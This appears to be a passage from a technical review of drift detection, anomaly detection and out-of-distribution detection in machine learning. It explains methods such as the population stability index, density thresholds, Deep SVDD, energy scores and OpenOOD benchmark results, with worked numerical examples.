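Both detectors need the true label for each case. A shop learns its sales the next day, but Gama and colleagues point out that a lender predicting bankruptcy within a year has to wait a year to find out. If a recession changes who repays, even a detector that needs few examples cannot react until the outcomes of the first affected loans are known. Labels may also be expensive or unreliable. For email, Gama and colleagues suggest asking users about selected messages.

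Time order also affects how researchers test these methods. Ordinary cross-validation shuffles the data, so a model could train on Thursday's cases and then predict Tuesday's. The usual alternative is test-then-train evaluation, also called prequential evaluation, in which the model predicts each example's label before training on it, so every example serves as both test and training data.

The result still depends on how the researcher averages the errors. Suppose a model is wrong on 10% of its first 9,000 examples and 50% of the next 1,000. Its error is 14% averaged over all 10,000 examples, but 50% over the latest 1,000. Gama and colleagues therefore discuss sliding windows and fading averages for evaluation as well as training. They also recommend comparing any method with the naive forecast that tomorrow will be like today.

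### Monitoring without labels

Engineers often have to watch a model for months before any labels arrive, so Huyen's *Designing Machine Learning Systems* covers monitoring inputs and predictions as well as accuracy. *Introducing MLOps* (2020), by Mark Treveil and colleagues, similarly separates checking predictions against the truth from looking for drift in the inputs, since both books are concerned with models that get worse after release. ("MLOps" is the work of running machine-learning models in practice.)

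The population stability index is a popular way to check inputs, especially among lenders. The engineer sorts an input into bins, such as age groups, and compares the share of cases in each bin in training, pᵢ, with the share in use, qᵢ:

PSI = Σ (qᵢ − pᵢ) ln(qᵢ/pᵢ)

A common rule of thumb is that a value below 0.1 means the population is stable and a value above 0.25 means it has changed greatly. In the retirement town, the share of old patients rises from 50% to 80%, so the index is 0.3 ln(0.8/0.5) − 0.3 ln(0.2/0.5) = 0.42. This is well above 0.25, even though the model's risk estimates are still correct there.

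The other two populations are more worrying. In this table, the model estimates a risk of 0.40 for every old patient and classifies nobody as ill, as before. The outcome index requires labels.

| New population | Index for ages | Index for outcomes | Share of wrong decisions | True risk if old |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retirement town | 0.42 | 0.04 | 25% → 34% | 0.40 |
| Research hospital | 0.04 | 0.27 | 25% → 50% | 0.67 |
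| Vaccinated town | 0 | 0.06 | 25% → 15% | 0.20 |

Monitoring ages raises an alarm only in the place where the model's estimates are right. In the vaccinated town, even labels may not reveal the problem. The index for outcomes stays below 0.1, and the Drift Detection Method would raise no alarm because the model makes fewer mistakes than before. ADWIN would respond because it detects changes in either direction. The most direct check is to compare predicted and actual risk within each age group, which would show a predicted risk of 0.40 against an actual risk of 0.20.

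The index also doesn't account for sample size. With ten bins and 100 cases from each period, chance alone produces an average value of about 0.18. A two-sample test allows for chance, but with a million patients in each period it would almost certainly detect a rise in the share of old patients from 50% to 50.3%, which hardly anyone would care about. An engineer needs the index to measure the size of the change and the test to measure the strength of the evidence.

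Applications built on language models are harder to monitor because tests need something measurable, and these applications take in and produce free text. A team might track the length, language or topic of each request, or convert requests into lists of numbers and test those. These tests only examine the requests, so they would miss a supplier's update to the model if users kept asking the same questions. A simple way to detect such a change is to run a fixed set of questions regularly and check the answers.

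### How well do the tests work?

According to Lu and colleagues, drift detection becomes a two-sample problem once somebody has chosen which two batches to compare. The experiments of Rabanser and colleagues are therefore relevant to both groups of texts. They used two standard sets of small images, one of handwritten digits and one of objects such as cars and birds. They then added noise, rotated or shifted images, removed examples of one class, or combined such changes, and varied the strength of the change and the share of images affected. Here is how often three of their methods detected a shift, averaged over all these cases:

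| What the test compares | 10 new images | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each output probability of a trained classifier | 19% | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| Each raw pixel | 3% | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| Accuracy of a classifier that separates old from new | 1% | 21% | 51% | 67% |

The first row uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which finds the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. If 30% of old images and 50% of new ones get a probability below 0.2 for "cat", the gap at that point is 20 percentage points. The method takes little extra work because the classifier already exists. But detection rates varied widely around the averages. With 100 images, the method detected 82% of large shifts and 14% of small ones. When the researchers removed examples of one class, which is label shift, it detected the change 7% of the time with 100 images and 70% with 10,000.

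Some of the shifts the test found were harmless. It detected a difference between the standard training and test sets of handwritten digits, which researchers had treated as coming from the same distribution. The difference was mostly that the sixes in the training set lean slightly to the right. The test also detected a shift when the old and new images showed the same objects from opposite sides, but the classifier did just as well on the new views.

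Rabanser and colleagues judge how harmful a shift is by labeling the most unusual new examples, which required labels for 0.1% to 1% of the examples. This method can exaggerate the harm. If a faulty camera ruins 10% of images and the model gets 95% of the rest right, its overall accuracy is still at least 85%, but its accuracy on the images the method selects might be close to zero.

A single comparison of two batches is also easier than continuous monitoring. A team that runs a test every day at the 5% level should expect about 18 false alarms a year even if nothing changes. Successive cases also often resemble each other, which breaks the tests' assumption of independent examples. Rabanser and colleagues left this problem to later work. D3, a detector in Khan and Sadaoui's comparison, monitors streams by repeatedly training a classifier to separate the newest inputs from slightly older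 ones. It needs no labels, but they report that it can find only linear changes.

An engineer can't tell what to repair from an input alarm alone. The data-stream surveys mostly assume that fresh labels are available and that the program should retrain itself. Huyen is more cautious, because many apparent shifts are internal errors, such as a bug in the code that prepares the data. If a bug has replaced every patient's age with zero, the right response is to fix the bug, because retraining would teach the model to ignore age.

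### When the model changes its own data

A deployed model can itself cause drift, as happened when the lender's applicants learned to wear Oxford shoes, though most of these methods treat drift as coming from outside the model. Huyen discusses "degenerate feedback loops", in which a model's predictions influence the data that later train it. A music service might happen to rank one of two equally good songs slightly higher. More people then see that song and click on it, so the next model ranks it higher still. An error-based detector may miss this, because users do click on what the service recommends. One remedy is to show some songs at random, which provides data on how people respond to songs the service would normally leave out.

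Gama and colleagues briefly acknowledge in their conclusion that the great majority of the work they survey ignores cases where a model influences its own feedback. They warn that researchers cannot compare methods on historical data in such cases. A lender's records, for instance, include repayment outcomes for accepted applicants but not for rejected ones. Researchers therefore cannot use those records to test a new model that would have accepted different people.

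Automatic retraining can make such a loop dangerous. Suppose doctors give preventive treatment to any group whose predicted risk is above 0.30, and the treatment halves the risk. Old patients have a predicted risk of 0.40, so they get the treatment and their actual risk falls to 0.20. A detector that compares predicted and actual risk reports real drift, and the program retrains the model on the latest records. The new model predicts a risk of 0.20 for old patients, which correctly matches those records, so the doctors stop treating them and their risk goes back up to 0.40. Faster detection would only make this happen sooner. The model needs data on who received the treatment, so that it can predict a patient's risk without it.

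## How do reviews of anomaly detection join classical statistics to deep learning?

Drift detection looks for changes in a whole population, while anomaly detection looks for single strange cases, such as a fraudulent payment or a damaged product. *Anomaly detection* (Chandola, Banerjee and Kumar, 2009) is the standard account of the classical methods. For each group of techniques, it states the assumption used to separate normal data from anomalies, which is a good habit for students to copy.

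In *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection*, Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues (2020) show that many neural detectors are classical methods that use a learned representation of the data instead of a fixed one. Their review is the best one for a reader who knows some statistics. They identify missed anomalies and false alarms as the harms, and warn that a model of normal data can fail when lighting or recording devices change. Guansong Pang and co-authors' 2021 review covers only deep methods and sorts them by whether the network extracts features for a separate detector, learns what normal data look like, or produces the anomaly score itself.

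Newer reviews tend to cover one field. *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* (Li, Kang and colleagues, 2025) covers data such as laser scans and focuses on objects that a system misclassifies or ignores, such as a kangaroo on the road. It reserves "anomaly detection" for familiar objects with an unfamiliar appearance. Ruff and colleagues use the term more broadly, also counting a dog among cats as an anomaly, and they treat OOD detection as the same problem with class labels as extra information. *Deep Learning for Anomaly Detection in Railway Systems* (2026) criticises catalogue-style reviews and adds a family of methods that forecast the next sensor reading and flag large errors.

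### A threshold on density

Let p(x) be the density of normal data at x, meaning how concentrated normal cases are around it. Ruff and colleagues call x an anomaly if p(x) is at or below a threshold τ. To set τ, a developer first chooses α, the share of normal cases that the detector may flag by mistake. The detector then accepts cases in the smallest region that contains a share 1 − α of normal data, which Ruff and colleagues call a density level set. For a measurement with a standard normal distribution and α = 5%, this region runs from −1.96 to 1.96, and τ is the density at its edges, about 0.058. With real data, the developer can score some held-out normal cases and set the threshold so that 5% of them score below it.

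The threshold fixes the false alarm rate but not the share of anomalies the detector misses, which depends on where the anomalies lie. Choosing the smallest region makes sense if anomalies are equally likely to fall anywhere, because the share missed is then proportional to the region's volume. Ruff and colleagues point out that several popular methods rely on this assumption implicitly.

When anomalies are rare, even a modest false alarm rate can make most alarms false. Suppose 10 of 10,000 payments are fraudulent. A detector with a false alarm rate of α = 5% that catches all ten also flags about 500 legitimate payments, so only about 2% of its alarms are real.

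### Three families of detector

Two thermometers in the same room can illustrate all three families. Each reading is in standard deviations from that thermometer's average, and the two thermometers' readings have a correlation of 0.9. On a hot day, both read 2. On another day, one reads 1 and the other reads −1. The second pair is more suspicious because thermometers in the same room should roughly agree.

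**Density estimation** models p(x) directly. Its simplest form fits a normal distribution with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, and scores each point by its squared Mahalanobis distance:

d² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

For two standardised readings a and b with correlation ρ, this becomes (a² + b² − 2ρab) / (1 − ρ²):

| Readings | Euclidean distance | Squared Mahalanobis distance | Normal readings that are further out |
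|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2) | 2.83 | 0.8/0.19 = 4.2 | 12% |
| (1, −1) | 1.41 | 3.8/0.19 = 20 | 0.005% |

Euclidean distance ranks the hot day as stranger, while Mahalanobis distance correctly picks out the disagreement. (In two dimensions, the share further out is exp(−d²/2).)

Mahalanobis distance is ordinary distance after a linear change of coordinates that removes the correlation and gives every direction the same spread. A normalising flow is the deep version. It replaces the linear change with a neural network f, made of invertible layers, and trains it so that the transformed data follow a simple distribution p_z, usually a standard normal. The density of an input is then

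p(x) = p_z(f(x)) × |det ∂f/∂x|

The second factor, the absolute determinant of f's derivatives, corrects for how much f stretches or squeezes the space around x.

**One-class classification** follows Vapnik's principle and learns only the boundary of the normal region, not the whole density. The one-class support vector machine maps the data into a feature space and separates them from the origin by the widest possible margin. A close relative, support vector data description (SVDD), looks for a small ball with centre c and radius R that holds most of the data:

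min over R, c: R² + (1/νn) Σᵢ max(0, ‖φ(xᵢ) − c‖² − R²)

Here φ is the mapping, and ν limits the share of training points outside the ball, so it roughly sets the false alarm rate. With the usual Gaussian kernel, the two methods are equivalent. A ball around the raw thermometer readings has the same flaw as Euclidean distance, but a ball in the kernel's feature space can produce a boundary that follows the shape of the data.

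Deep SVDD learns the mapping with a neural network φ_ω, where ω stands for the network's weights. Its simplest version drops the radius and pulls every training example towards the centre:

min over ω: (1/n) Σᵢ ‖φ_ω(xᵢ) − c‖² + regularisation

The score of a new input is its distance from c. This objective has a perfect but useless solution, in which the network ignores its input and always outputs c. The training loss is then zero, and so is the score of every anomaly. A network can do this by setting its weights to zero and storing c in the constant, or bias, term of its last layer. Removing the bias terms and fixing c at a nonzero point prevents this. Ruff and colleagues list other remedies, such as freezing a pretrained network or adding some examples of anomalies.

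**Reconstruction** compresses an input, restores it and measures the error. Principal component analysis (PCA) keeps only the directions in which normal data vary most. With one direction for the thermometers, PCA keeps their average and discards their difference. It restores (2, 2) exactly but turns (1, −1) into (0, 0), a squared error of 2. An autoencoder uses one neural network to encode the input as a short list of numbers and another to decode it. If both networks are linear, the best solution uses the same directions as PCA.

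Good reconstruction doesn't prove that an input is normal. PCA also reconstructs (50, 50) exactly, although working thermometers in that room would never give those readings. Ruff and colleagues describe a similar failure in which an autoencoder trained on handwritten digits reconstructs an all-black image well.

### When the wrong images look more likely

Density models can fail in a more surprising way. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, wanted to stop classifiers from making confident mistakes on unfamiliar inputs. They trained a normalising flow called Glow on small photographs of animals and vehicles, then scored photographs of house numbers. The scores are in bits per dimension, where a lower number means a higher likelihood:

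| Training images | Score on training images | Score on new images of the same kind | Score on unfamiliar digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals and vehicles | 3.39 | 3.46 | 2.39 (house numbers) |
| Clothing | 2.90 | 2.96 | 1.83 (handwritten) |

Each colour image has 3,072 dimensions, so a gap of one bit per dimension makes the typical density of a house number about 2 to the power 3,000 times that of a training photograph. A density threshold would therefore accept the house numbers, and raising it would reject the animals first. Two other kinds of generative model, variational autoencoders and PixelCNNs, gave the same result, and averaging five Glow models made almost no difference. However, a model trained on house numbers did not assign higher density to the animals.

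Nalisnick and colleagues' explanation is that the house numbers "sit inside" the photographs, with a similar average for each pixel but less variation. If two sets of images have the same mean, the gap in average log density for one pixel is approximately

½ × curvature × (variance of new images − variance of training images)

The log density of a bell-shaped distribution has negative curvature. If the new images vary less, the change in variance is also negative, so the product of the two is positive and the new images score higher. For a standard normal pixel and new images with a variance of 0.25, the gain is 0.375 per pixel, which adds up to a large total over thousands of pixels. The formula correctly predicts that making images greyer raises their likelihood, but it is an approximation, and its derivation covers only a restricted kind of flow.

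Ruff and colleagues review later evidence that the likelihood mostly reflects simple background statistics, so plain images get high likelihoods whatever they show. Another explanation is geometric. In 3,072 dimensions, the density of a standard normal distribution is highest at the centre, but almost every sample lies about √3,072 ≈ 55 units away, so the densest point is not typical. One remedy is to flag inputs whose density is either unusually high or unusually low.

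### Density depends on the coordinates

Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, argue that better models would not remove the underlying problem. They reason that recoding data reversibly loses no information, so it shouldn't change which cases are anomalies. But it does change their density, as in the 2009 book's example of squaring every measurement. They worry that systems acting on unusual inputs could behave dangerously or produce discriminatory outcomes.

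Le Lan and Dinh show that a reversible recoding of the data can make density useless for detecting anomalies. For example, replacing each thermometer reading with its percentile spreads the values evenly between 0 and 1. The density is then 1 everywhere, so no density threshold can separate an unusual reading from an average one. They also prove that for almost any set of positive scores, some reversible recoding makes the densities equal to those scores. With two or more dimensions, a recoding can swap the densities of a normal point and an anomaly while leaving the overall distribution unchanged. Training a flow to produce a standard normal distribution therefore doesn't determine which inputs it places near the centre.

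Le Lan and Dinh point out that camera settings and image processing recode the data, often in ways that developers don't fully understand, though they accept that people rarely choose coordinates to fool a detector.

Their remedy, which resembles the one in the 2009 book, is to divide p(x) by a background density. A change of coordinates multiplies both densities by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same. The methods for estimating importance weights can also estimate this ratio, given samples from the background. But choosing a background means guessing how anomalies are distributed. An ordinary density threshold implicitly assumes that they are spread evenly over whatever coordinates the data use.

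It is less clear whether this explains the house numbers. Le Lan and Dinh cite a rival argument that photographs of animals and house numbers don't overlap at all, so the result comes from errors in the models. They answer that even slight noise would make the two overlap. But slight noise would give a house number only a tiny density under the true distribution of animal photographs, so a perfect model of the pixels should still reject it. Model error is therefore the better explanation of that experiment. The networks are long obsolete, but Le Lan and Dinh's argument holds for a perfect model, so it applies to newer networks too.

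### Testing a detector when anomalies are rare

Ruff and colleagues describe three ways to get anomalies for testing a detector. Researchers can treat some classes of an ordinary dataset as anomalies, damage normal examples artificially, or ask experts to label real anomalies. Real anomalies are the best test, but they are scarce, and future ones may look different from those already collected.

The usual measure of a detector is AUROC, the probability that it gives a higher score to a random anomaly than to a random normal case. Guessing gives 50%. AUROC doesn't depend on how rare anomalies are, so it can be high even when nearly all of a detector's alarms are false. If a fraud team can investigate only 100 payments a day, it is more useful to measure how many of the 100 highest-scoring payments are fraudulent.

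Ruff and colleagues compared nine detectors on damaged images of digits and on photographs of faulty products. These are some of the AUROC results, in per cent:

| Test | Normal distribution | PCA | Deep one-class | Autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits in fog | 100 | 98 | 17 | 100 |
| Rotated digits | 31 | 25 | 66 | 53 |
| Faulty tiles | 69 | 56 | 97 | 52 |
| Faulty toothbrushes | 94 | 98 | 96 | 49 |

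The deep one-class method was best on nine of the fifteen products, helped by a network already trained on other images, but it did far worse than guessing on images with fog. No family of methods was best on every test, so a method's average over many tests is a poor guide to how it will do on a new one.

A detector can also score well for the wrong reason. On photographs of wood, the best method was kernel density estimation, which places a smooth bump on every training example and adds them up. It reached an AUROC of 95%, but a check of which pixels drove its scores showed that it was reacting to the grain and not to the stains. Blurring the grain lowered the AUROC to 87%, which Ruff and colleagues consider more realistic. This fixed the problem only partly at best, since the match between the important pixels and the real defects rose only from 0.34 to 0.38, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

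Röchner, Klüttermann and colleagues (2025), in *We Need to Rethink Benchmarking in Anomaly Detection*, argue that such problems have hidden a lack of progress. They tested a deliberately trivial rule that scores each case by the share of its features that fall outside the middle 90% of the training values. On ADBench, a large collection of datasets, this rule ranked second of five methods and was not statistically different from three deep detectors. Yet it would flag the harmless hot day and miss the disagreeing thermometers. The deep methods ran with standard settings, so careful tuning might have improved their results. Röchner and colleagues want researchers to compare methods within groups of similar applications, such as those where fraudsters or hackers deliberately hide their anomalies.

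Tuning a detector is hard without labelled anomalies, because a developer can't tell which settings work best. In a medical example, Ruff and colleagues trained a one-class support vector machine on thyroid measurements and used nine labelled anomalies to choose the kernel's width. Putting the six measurements on similar scales raised the best AUROC on this small set from 84% to 99%. On the test set, the detector raised false alarms for about 15% of healthy patients, as planned, and missed none of the ill ones. But that set included only about 28 ill patients, and a detector that misses one in ten would still have a 5% chance of catching them all.

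## What do surveys of OOD detection teach, and do the detectors work?

Anomaly detectors usually learn from normal data without class labels. Most OOD detectors instead start from a trained classifier and use its outputs or internal features to judge whether an input belongs to any class it was trained on. Yang and colleagues wrote the best-known survey of these methods because researchers in five overlapping fields were working separately and using definitions that confused newcomers.

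### Five names for related tasks

The survey sorts the fields by the kind of shift they look for.

| Task | What makes an input strange | Must the system also classify familiar inputs? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anomaly detection | Changed appearance, or a new class | No | A damaged product on an assembly line |
| Novelty detection | A new class | No | A hot-dog detector receives a photo of a steak |
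| Open-set recognition | A new class | Yes | A classifier for the digits 0–5 receives a 7 |
| OOD detection | Usually a new class | Yes | A classifier for animals and vehicles receives a house number |
| Outlier detection | Any difference from the majority | No | Someone removes stray images from a dataset |

Outlier detection differs from the related problems because all the data are available at once, with no separate training set. Some of the other distinctions are mostly custom. Yang and colleagues say that novelty detection is the same problem as finding anomalies of a new class, except that its researchers see a new class as something to learn from and not as a fault or fraud. They also say that open-set recognition and OOD detection solve the same problem. Researchers in open-set recognition usually split one dataset's classes into known and unknown, while those in OOD detection take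 the unknown classes from a different dataset. Two datasets can also differ in cameras, resolution or image processing, so a detector tested this way can score well by reacting to those differences.

Later surveys, including *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era*, keep much of this scheme. Yang and colleagues recommend another 2021 survey, by Mohammadreza Salehi and co-authors, for detailed explanations of individual methods. Tamang and colleagues use a simpler division between changed inputs and new classes. For example, a model that knows only cats and dogs should still recognise a dog in a raincoat but reject a fox. Their formula for achieving both adds the best model for one to the best model for the other. But a developer needs a single model that does both, and Yang and colleagues warn that there may be a trade-off between them.

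### Scores from a classifier's output

For each class c, a neural network produces a raw score called a logit, z_c. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

p_c = exp(z_c) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The simplest detector uses the **maximum softmax probability**, which is the largest p_c. It flags an input if this confidence is below a threshold.

**ODIN** changes this score in two ways. It divides every logit by a large number T, the temperature, before applying softmax. It also nudges every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the classifier's confidence:

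x̃ = x + ε sign(∇ₓ log p_max(x; T))

Here p_max(x; T) is the largest probability at temperature T, and ε sets the size of the nudge. The detector then scores x̃ instead of x. This helps because the nudge tends to raise confidence more for familiar inputs than for strange ones. At a high temperature, the ranking of inputs depends on how far the top logit is above the average logit.

**Energy** combines all the logits without turning them into probabilities:

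E(x) = −log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Familiar inputs should have lower energy. Three sets of logits show what each score can distinguish:

| Logits | Softmax confidence | Top logit minus average | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 1, 0) | 0.94 | 2.3 | −4.07 |
| (14, 11, 10) | 0.94 | 2.3 | −14.07 |
| (4, 1.3, −10) | 0.94 | 5.6 | −4.07 |

Softmax confidence is the same for all three sets of logits. Adding 10 to every logit changes the energy but not the softmax scores, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits, whatever the temperature. ODIN's temperature scaling distinguishes the third set from the other two, while energy distinguishes the second.

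The energy score relies on familiar inputs having larger logits, but ordinary training doesn't directly enforce this. The usual training loss depends only on the softmax probabilities, so the logits (4, 1, 0) and (14, 11, 10) give the same loss.

### Distances, neighbours and practice outliers

Other detectors use the network's features φ(x), the vector from which its last layer computes the logits. The Mahalanobis detector measures the Mahalanobis distance from φ(x) to the nearest class mean, using one covariance matrix for all classes.

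The nearest-neighbour detector measures the distance from φ(x) to its kth nearest training example and makes no assumption about the shape of a class. If a class's features form a ring, the empty centre has a Mahalanobis distance of zero, but it is far from every training example. However, the developer has to store the training features, which takes memory and can expose private data.

Outlier exposure changes the training itself. The developer collects examples of strange inputs and trains the network to be unsure about them:

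loss = E_familiar[CE(f(x), y)] + α E_outliers[CE(f(x′), u)]

CE is cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, and u gives every class the same probability, such as ⅓ each for three classes. The weight α sets how much the outliers count.

Models that link images to text allow another approach, because a developer can describe strange inputs in words. Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026), in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, who consider OOD detection a prerequisite for safe deployment, give the formula for a method called NegLabel. Let a(x, t) = exp(similarity of image x and label t / 0.01). The score is

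s(x) = Σ a(x, known labels) / [Σ a(x, known labels) + Σ a(x, other labels)]

Suppose a food classifier receives a selfie whose similarity is 0.28 to "pizza" and 0.31 to "face". If those are the only labels, the score is 1/(1 + e³), or about 0.05, so the detector flags the photo. Flagging it depends on someone having included a label that fits the unusual image.

### Near, far and OpenOOD

The first *OpenOOD* paper defines near-OOD images as those that differ from the training images only in class, and far-OOD images as those that also look obviously different. For CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, photographs of other objects are near-OOD and handwritten digits are far-OOD. According to OpenOOD's leaderboard page, *A standardized benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023), researchers tested their methods so inconsistently that it was unclear which ones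 worked.

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *OpenOOD v1.5*, tested about 40 methods under common rules. They worry about unreliable systems meeting unknown inputs, including rare and extreme events. Their largest test uses ImageNet-1K, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. These are some of the AUROC results, in per cent:

| Detector | CIFAR-10, near | ImageNet-1K, near | ImageNet-1K, far |
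|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 88.0 | 76.0 | 85.2 |
| ODIN | 82.9 | 74.8 | 89.5 |
| Energy | 87.6 | 75.9 | 89.5 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 84.2 | 55.4 | 74.3 |
| Nearest neighbours | 90.6 | 71.1 | 90.2 |
| ASH | 75.3 | 78.2 | 95.7 |
| Outlier exposure | 94.8 | not tested | not tested |

ASH, which reshapes the network's internal activations before scoring, was the best of these on ImageNet and the worst on CIFAR-10. It also did much worse on transformers than on the older type of network in the table. Fahim Tajwar and co-authors had already reported such inconsistent rankings in their 2021 paper *No True State-of-the-Art?*. A developer therefore can't pick a detector from a leaderboard without checking that the network and images are similar to their own.

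The near and far labels are also defined differently for different datasets. For ImageNet, Zhang and colleagues sorted the test sets by how well detectors did on them, so the near-OOD images are harder by definition. For CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, they sorted by content, and softmax confidence did slightly better on near images (80.3%) than on far ones (77.8%).

Outlier exposure had the highest near-OOD score on CIFAR-100, at 88.3%, but the outliers it trained on closely resembled one of the two near-OOD test sets. On far-OOD images it scored 81.4%, below some methods that used no outliers.

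A further test adds blurred, redrawn and resampled pictures of the known classes, which a detector should accept. Including them lowered the near-OOD AUROC of most methods on ImageNet by more than 10 points, with the AUROC for softmax confidence falling from 76.0% to 60.8%. Many detectors evidently flag unusual styles as well as new classes. Adding such a detector to a system that refuses every flagged input could make the system less useful under covariate shift.

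These networks are now old, and the rankings have since changed. Rozumnyi and colleagues tested 21 detectors on eight classifiers, including recent ones trained on far more data. Versions of Mahalanobis distance that first scale all feature vectors to the same length did best on six of the eight classifiers, although plain Mahalanobis distance had performed close to chance on near-OOD images in 2023.

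Their new test set is much harder than its predecessors. It has 655 images that the makers of ImageNet mistakenly assigned to one of its 1,000 classes, such as a Denison barb, a small fish, labelled "electric ray". At the threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images, the best ordinary classifier and detector accepted 64.4% of the mislabelled ones, a rate called FPR95, and no combination of any kind got below 51%. The leading methods' FPR95 was about 3.8 times as high as on NINCO, one of OpenOOD's near sets, which implies they accepted roughly a fifth of NINCO's images. People had already confused the new set's images with known classes, so it measures performance on unusually difficult inputs.

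Even deciding which images belong in such a test is difficult. Earlier annotators had marked 474 ImageNet images as belonging to none of the classes. Rozumnyi and colleagues checked them using image searches and a language model, and found that 197 contained an object from a known class.

### What a threshold means in use

AUROC averages over all thresholds, but a deployed detector uses only one. Suppose 100 of 100,000 inputs are OOD and a detector has an FPR95 of 30%, meaning that the threshold that accepts 95% of in-distribution inputs also accepts 30% of OOD inputs. At that threshold, the detector flags 70 OOD inputs and 4,995 of the 99,900 in-distribution inputs, so only about 1.4% of the flagged inputs are OOD.

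A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but also catches fewer OOD inputs. If familiar and OOD scores both follow normal distributions with the same spread, this detector has an AUROC of 94%, which would look excellent on a leaderboard. But if its threshold allowed only 100 false alarms, it would catch about 18 of the 100 OOD inputs. For the food classifier, 5,000 false alarms might just mean asking some users to take another photo, but a car that handed control back to its driver that often would be unusable.

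Benchmarks hide this problem because so many of their inputs are out-of-distribution. In OpenOOD's ImageNet test, one near-OOD set alone has 49,000 images, compared with 45,000 in-distribution images.

Papers define FPR95 in two ways, so readers should also check which one a paper uses. Zhang and colleagues count OOD inputs as the positives, so their figure is the share of familiar inputs flagged when the detector catches 95% of OOD inputs. The two definitions can give very different results. If familiar scores have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and OOD scores have mean 2 and standard deviation 2, FPR95 is 43% by the definition used here and 90% by theirs. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) reports an average FPR95 of 51% for softmax confidence on far ImageNet images. Its AUROC figures match OpenOOD's, so it probably uses OpenOOD's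 definition, and the 51% shouldn't be compared with the results of Rozumnyi and colleagues.

### When can anyone learn to detect the unknown?

In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022), Zhen Fang and co-authors call detection learnable if some method, given enough familiar data, comes close to the best possible detector whatever the OOD inputs are. They prove that detection is not learnable in several settings, including ones where familiar and OOD inputs can overlap.

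For example, familiar inputs might be spread evenly over the numbers 1 to 10. If the OOD inputs are 11 to 20, the best detector accepts everything up to 10. If they are instead spread over 6 to 10, that detector misses all of them. Flagging 6 to 10 would catch them all but also flag half the familiar inputs, which is better if both kinds of mistake count equally. The training data are the same in both cases, so no method can choose the best detector in each.

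Fang and co-authors also proved that detection can be learnable under some conditions. For example, when the number of possible inputs is finite, it can be learnable if familiar and OOD inputs never overlap and the detector can draw almost any boundary. The impossibility results therefore rule out a universal guarantee, but a detector may still work well for a particular use, provided the developer specifies something about which OOD inputs to expect.

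### Unsure and unfamiliar are different

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) makes a more practical criticism, about classifiers that confidently give the wrong label. Softmax and energy scores measure whether a classifier is unsure which known class to choose, and distance scores measure whether the classifier's features for an input are unusual. Neither measures whether the input came from a different distribution. A classifier trained only on cars and trucks has no reason to learn what distinguishes a truck from a dog, so it may confidently call a dog a truck.

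In one experiment, a small network trained on airplanes, cats and trucks was 95% accurate on those three classes, but its features for dogs, which it had not been trained on, almost entirely overlapped with its features for cats. Detecting the dogs by Mahalanobis distance gave an AUROC of 54%, barely better than guessing.

Conversely, a classifier has low confidence on a familiar photograph that shows several objects, because it is unsure which one to name. When Li and colleagues used confidence to separate such photographs from images of new classes, the AUROC was only about 60%.

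Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the features of both familiar and OOD images, an advantage no real detector has, to see how much a better distance score could help. Even with features from DINOv2, a very large network, the classifier's AUROC was more than 5 points short of perfect on a difficult test set. They call this shortfall irreducible, which is too strong, because a curved boundary might separate features that a linear one cannot. More usefully, they found that keeping only the features that best separated familiar from OOD images raised the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 points on average, but the best features for one OOD dataset made detection worse on others.

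The usual remedies have limits too. Outlier exposure improved detection on most of the tests, but it cut accuracy by more than 10% on familiar classes in an unfamiliar style. Adding an "anything else" class worked only when the training examples for that class resembled the ones in the test. A network trained to recognize keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else", could reject bottles and cans but did badly on hamsters and mice.

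Even a perfect density model may not be the best detector. Suppose familiar and OOD inputs are normally distributed with means 0 and 2, and both have standard deviation 1. Scoring inputs by the true density of familiar inputs gives −3 and 3 the same score and yields an AUROC of 86%. Treating larger numbers as more likely to be OOD raises the AUROC to 92%, but this requires knowing that the OOD inputs lie on that side.

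One of the paper's examples is less convincing. The language model BART, trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, accepted over 95% of the examples from a second dataset. That dataset has the same task and three labels, so a developer might well want the model to accept them.

Li and colleagues recommend methods that estimate the probability that an input comes from a different distribution. That probability is the right thing to estimate, but doing so requires assumptions about the OOD inputs, as the theory of Fang and co-authors would suggest. An imperfect stand-in for it can still be useful. ASH's 95.7% on far images shows that strange inputs often produce unusual outputs, though they aren't guaranteed to.

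### Learning the dataset instead of the novelty

Some developers fit a detector on examples of OOD data, usually half the images in an OOD dataset, and test it on the other half. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset identity, not novelty*, point out that the detector may simply learn to recognise that dataset. They warn that a practitioner could then install a detector whose reported performance doesn't carry over to strange inputs from a new source.

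They compared the usual test with one on an OOD dataset that the detector had never seen. These are average AUROC results, in per cent:

| What the developer fits | ImageNet, same dataset | ImageNet, new dataset | CIFAR-100, same dataset | CIFAR-100, new dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 89.1 | 89.1 | 80.8 | 80.8 |
| One constant, chosen on a separate validation dataset | 89.4 | 89.4 | 80.7 | 80.7 |
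| A linear rule on 13 summary measures | 92.1 | 90.2 | 85.2 | 80.4 |
| A linear rule on all features | 98.9 | 91.7 | 94.5 | 74.7 |

On ImageNet, about three-quarters of the gain from using all the features disappears on a new dataset. On CIFAR-100, the fitted detector does worse than an unfitted one.

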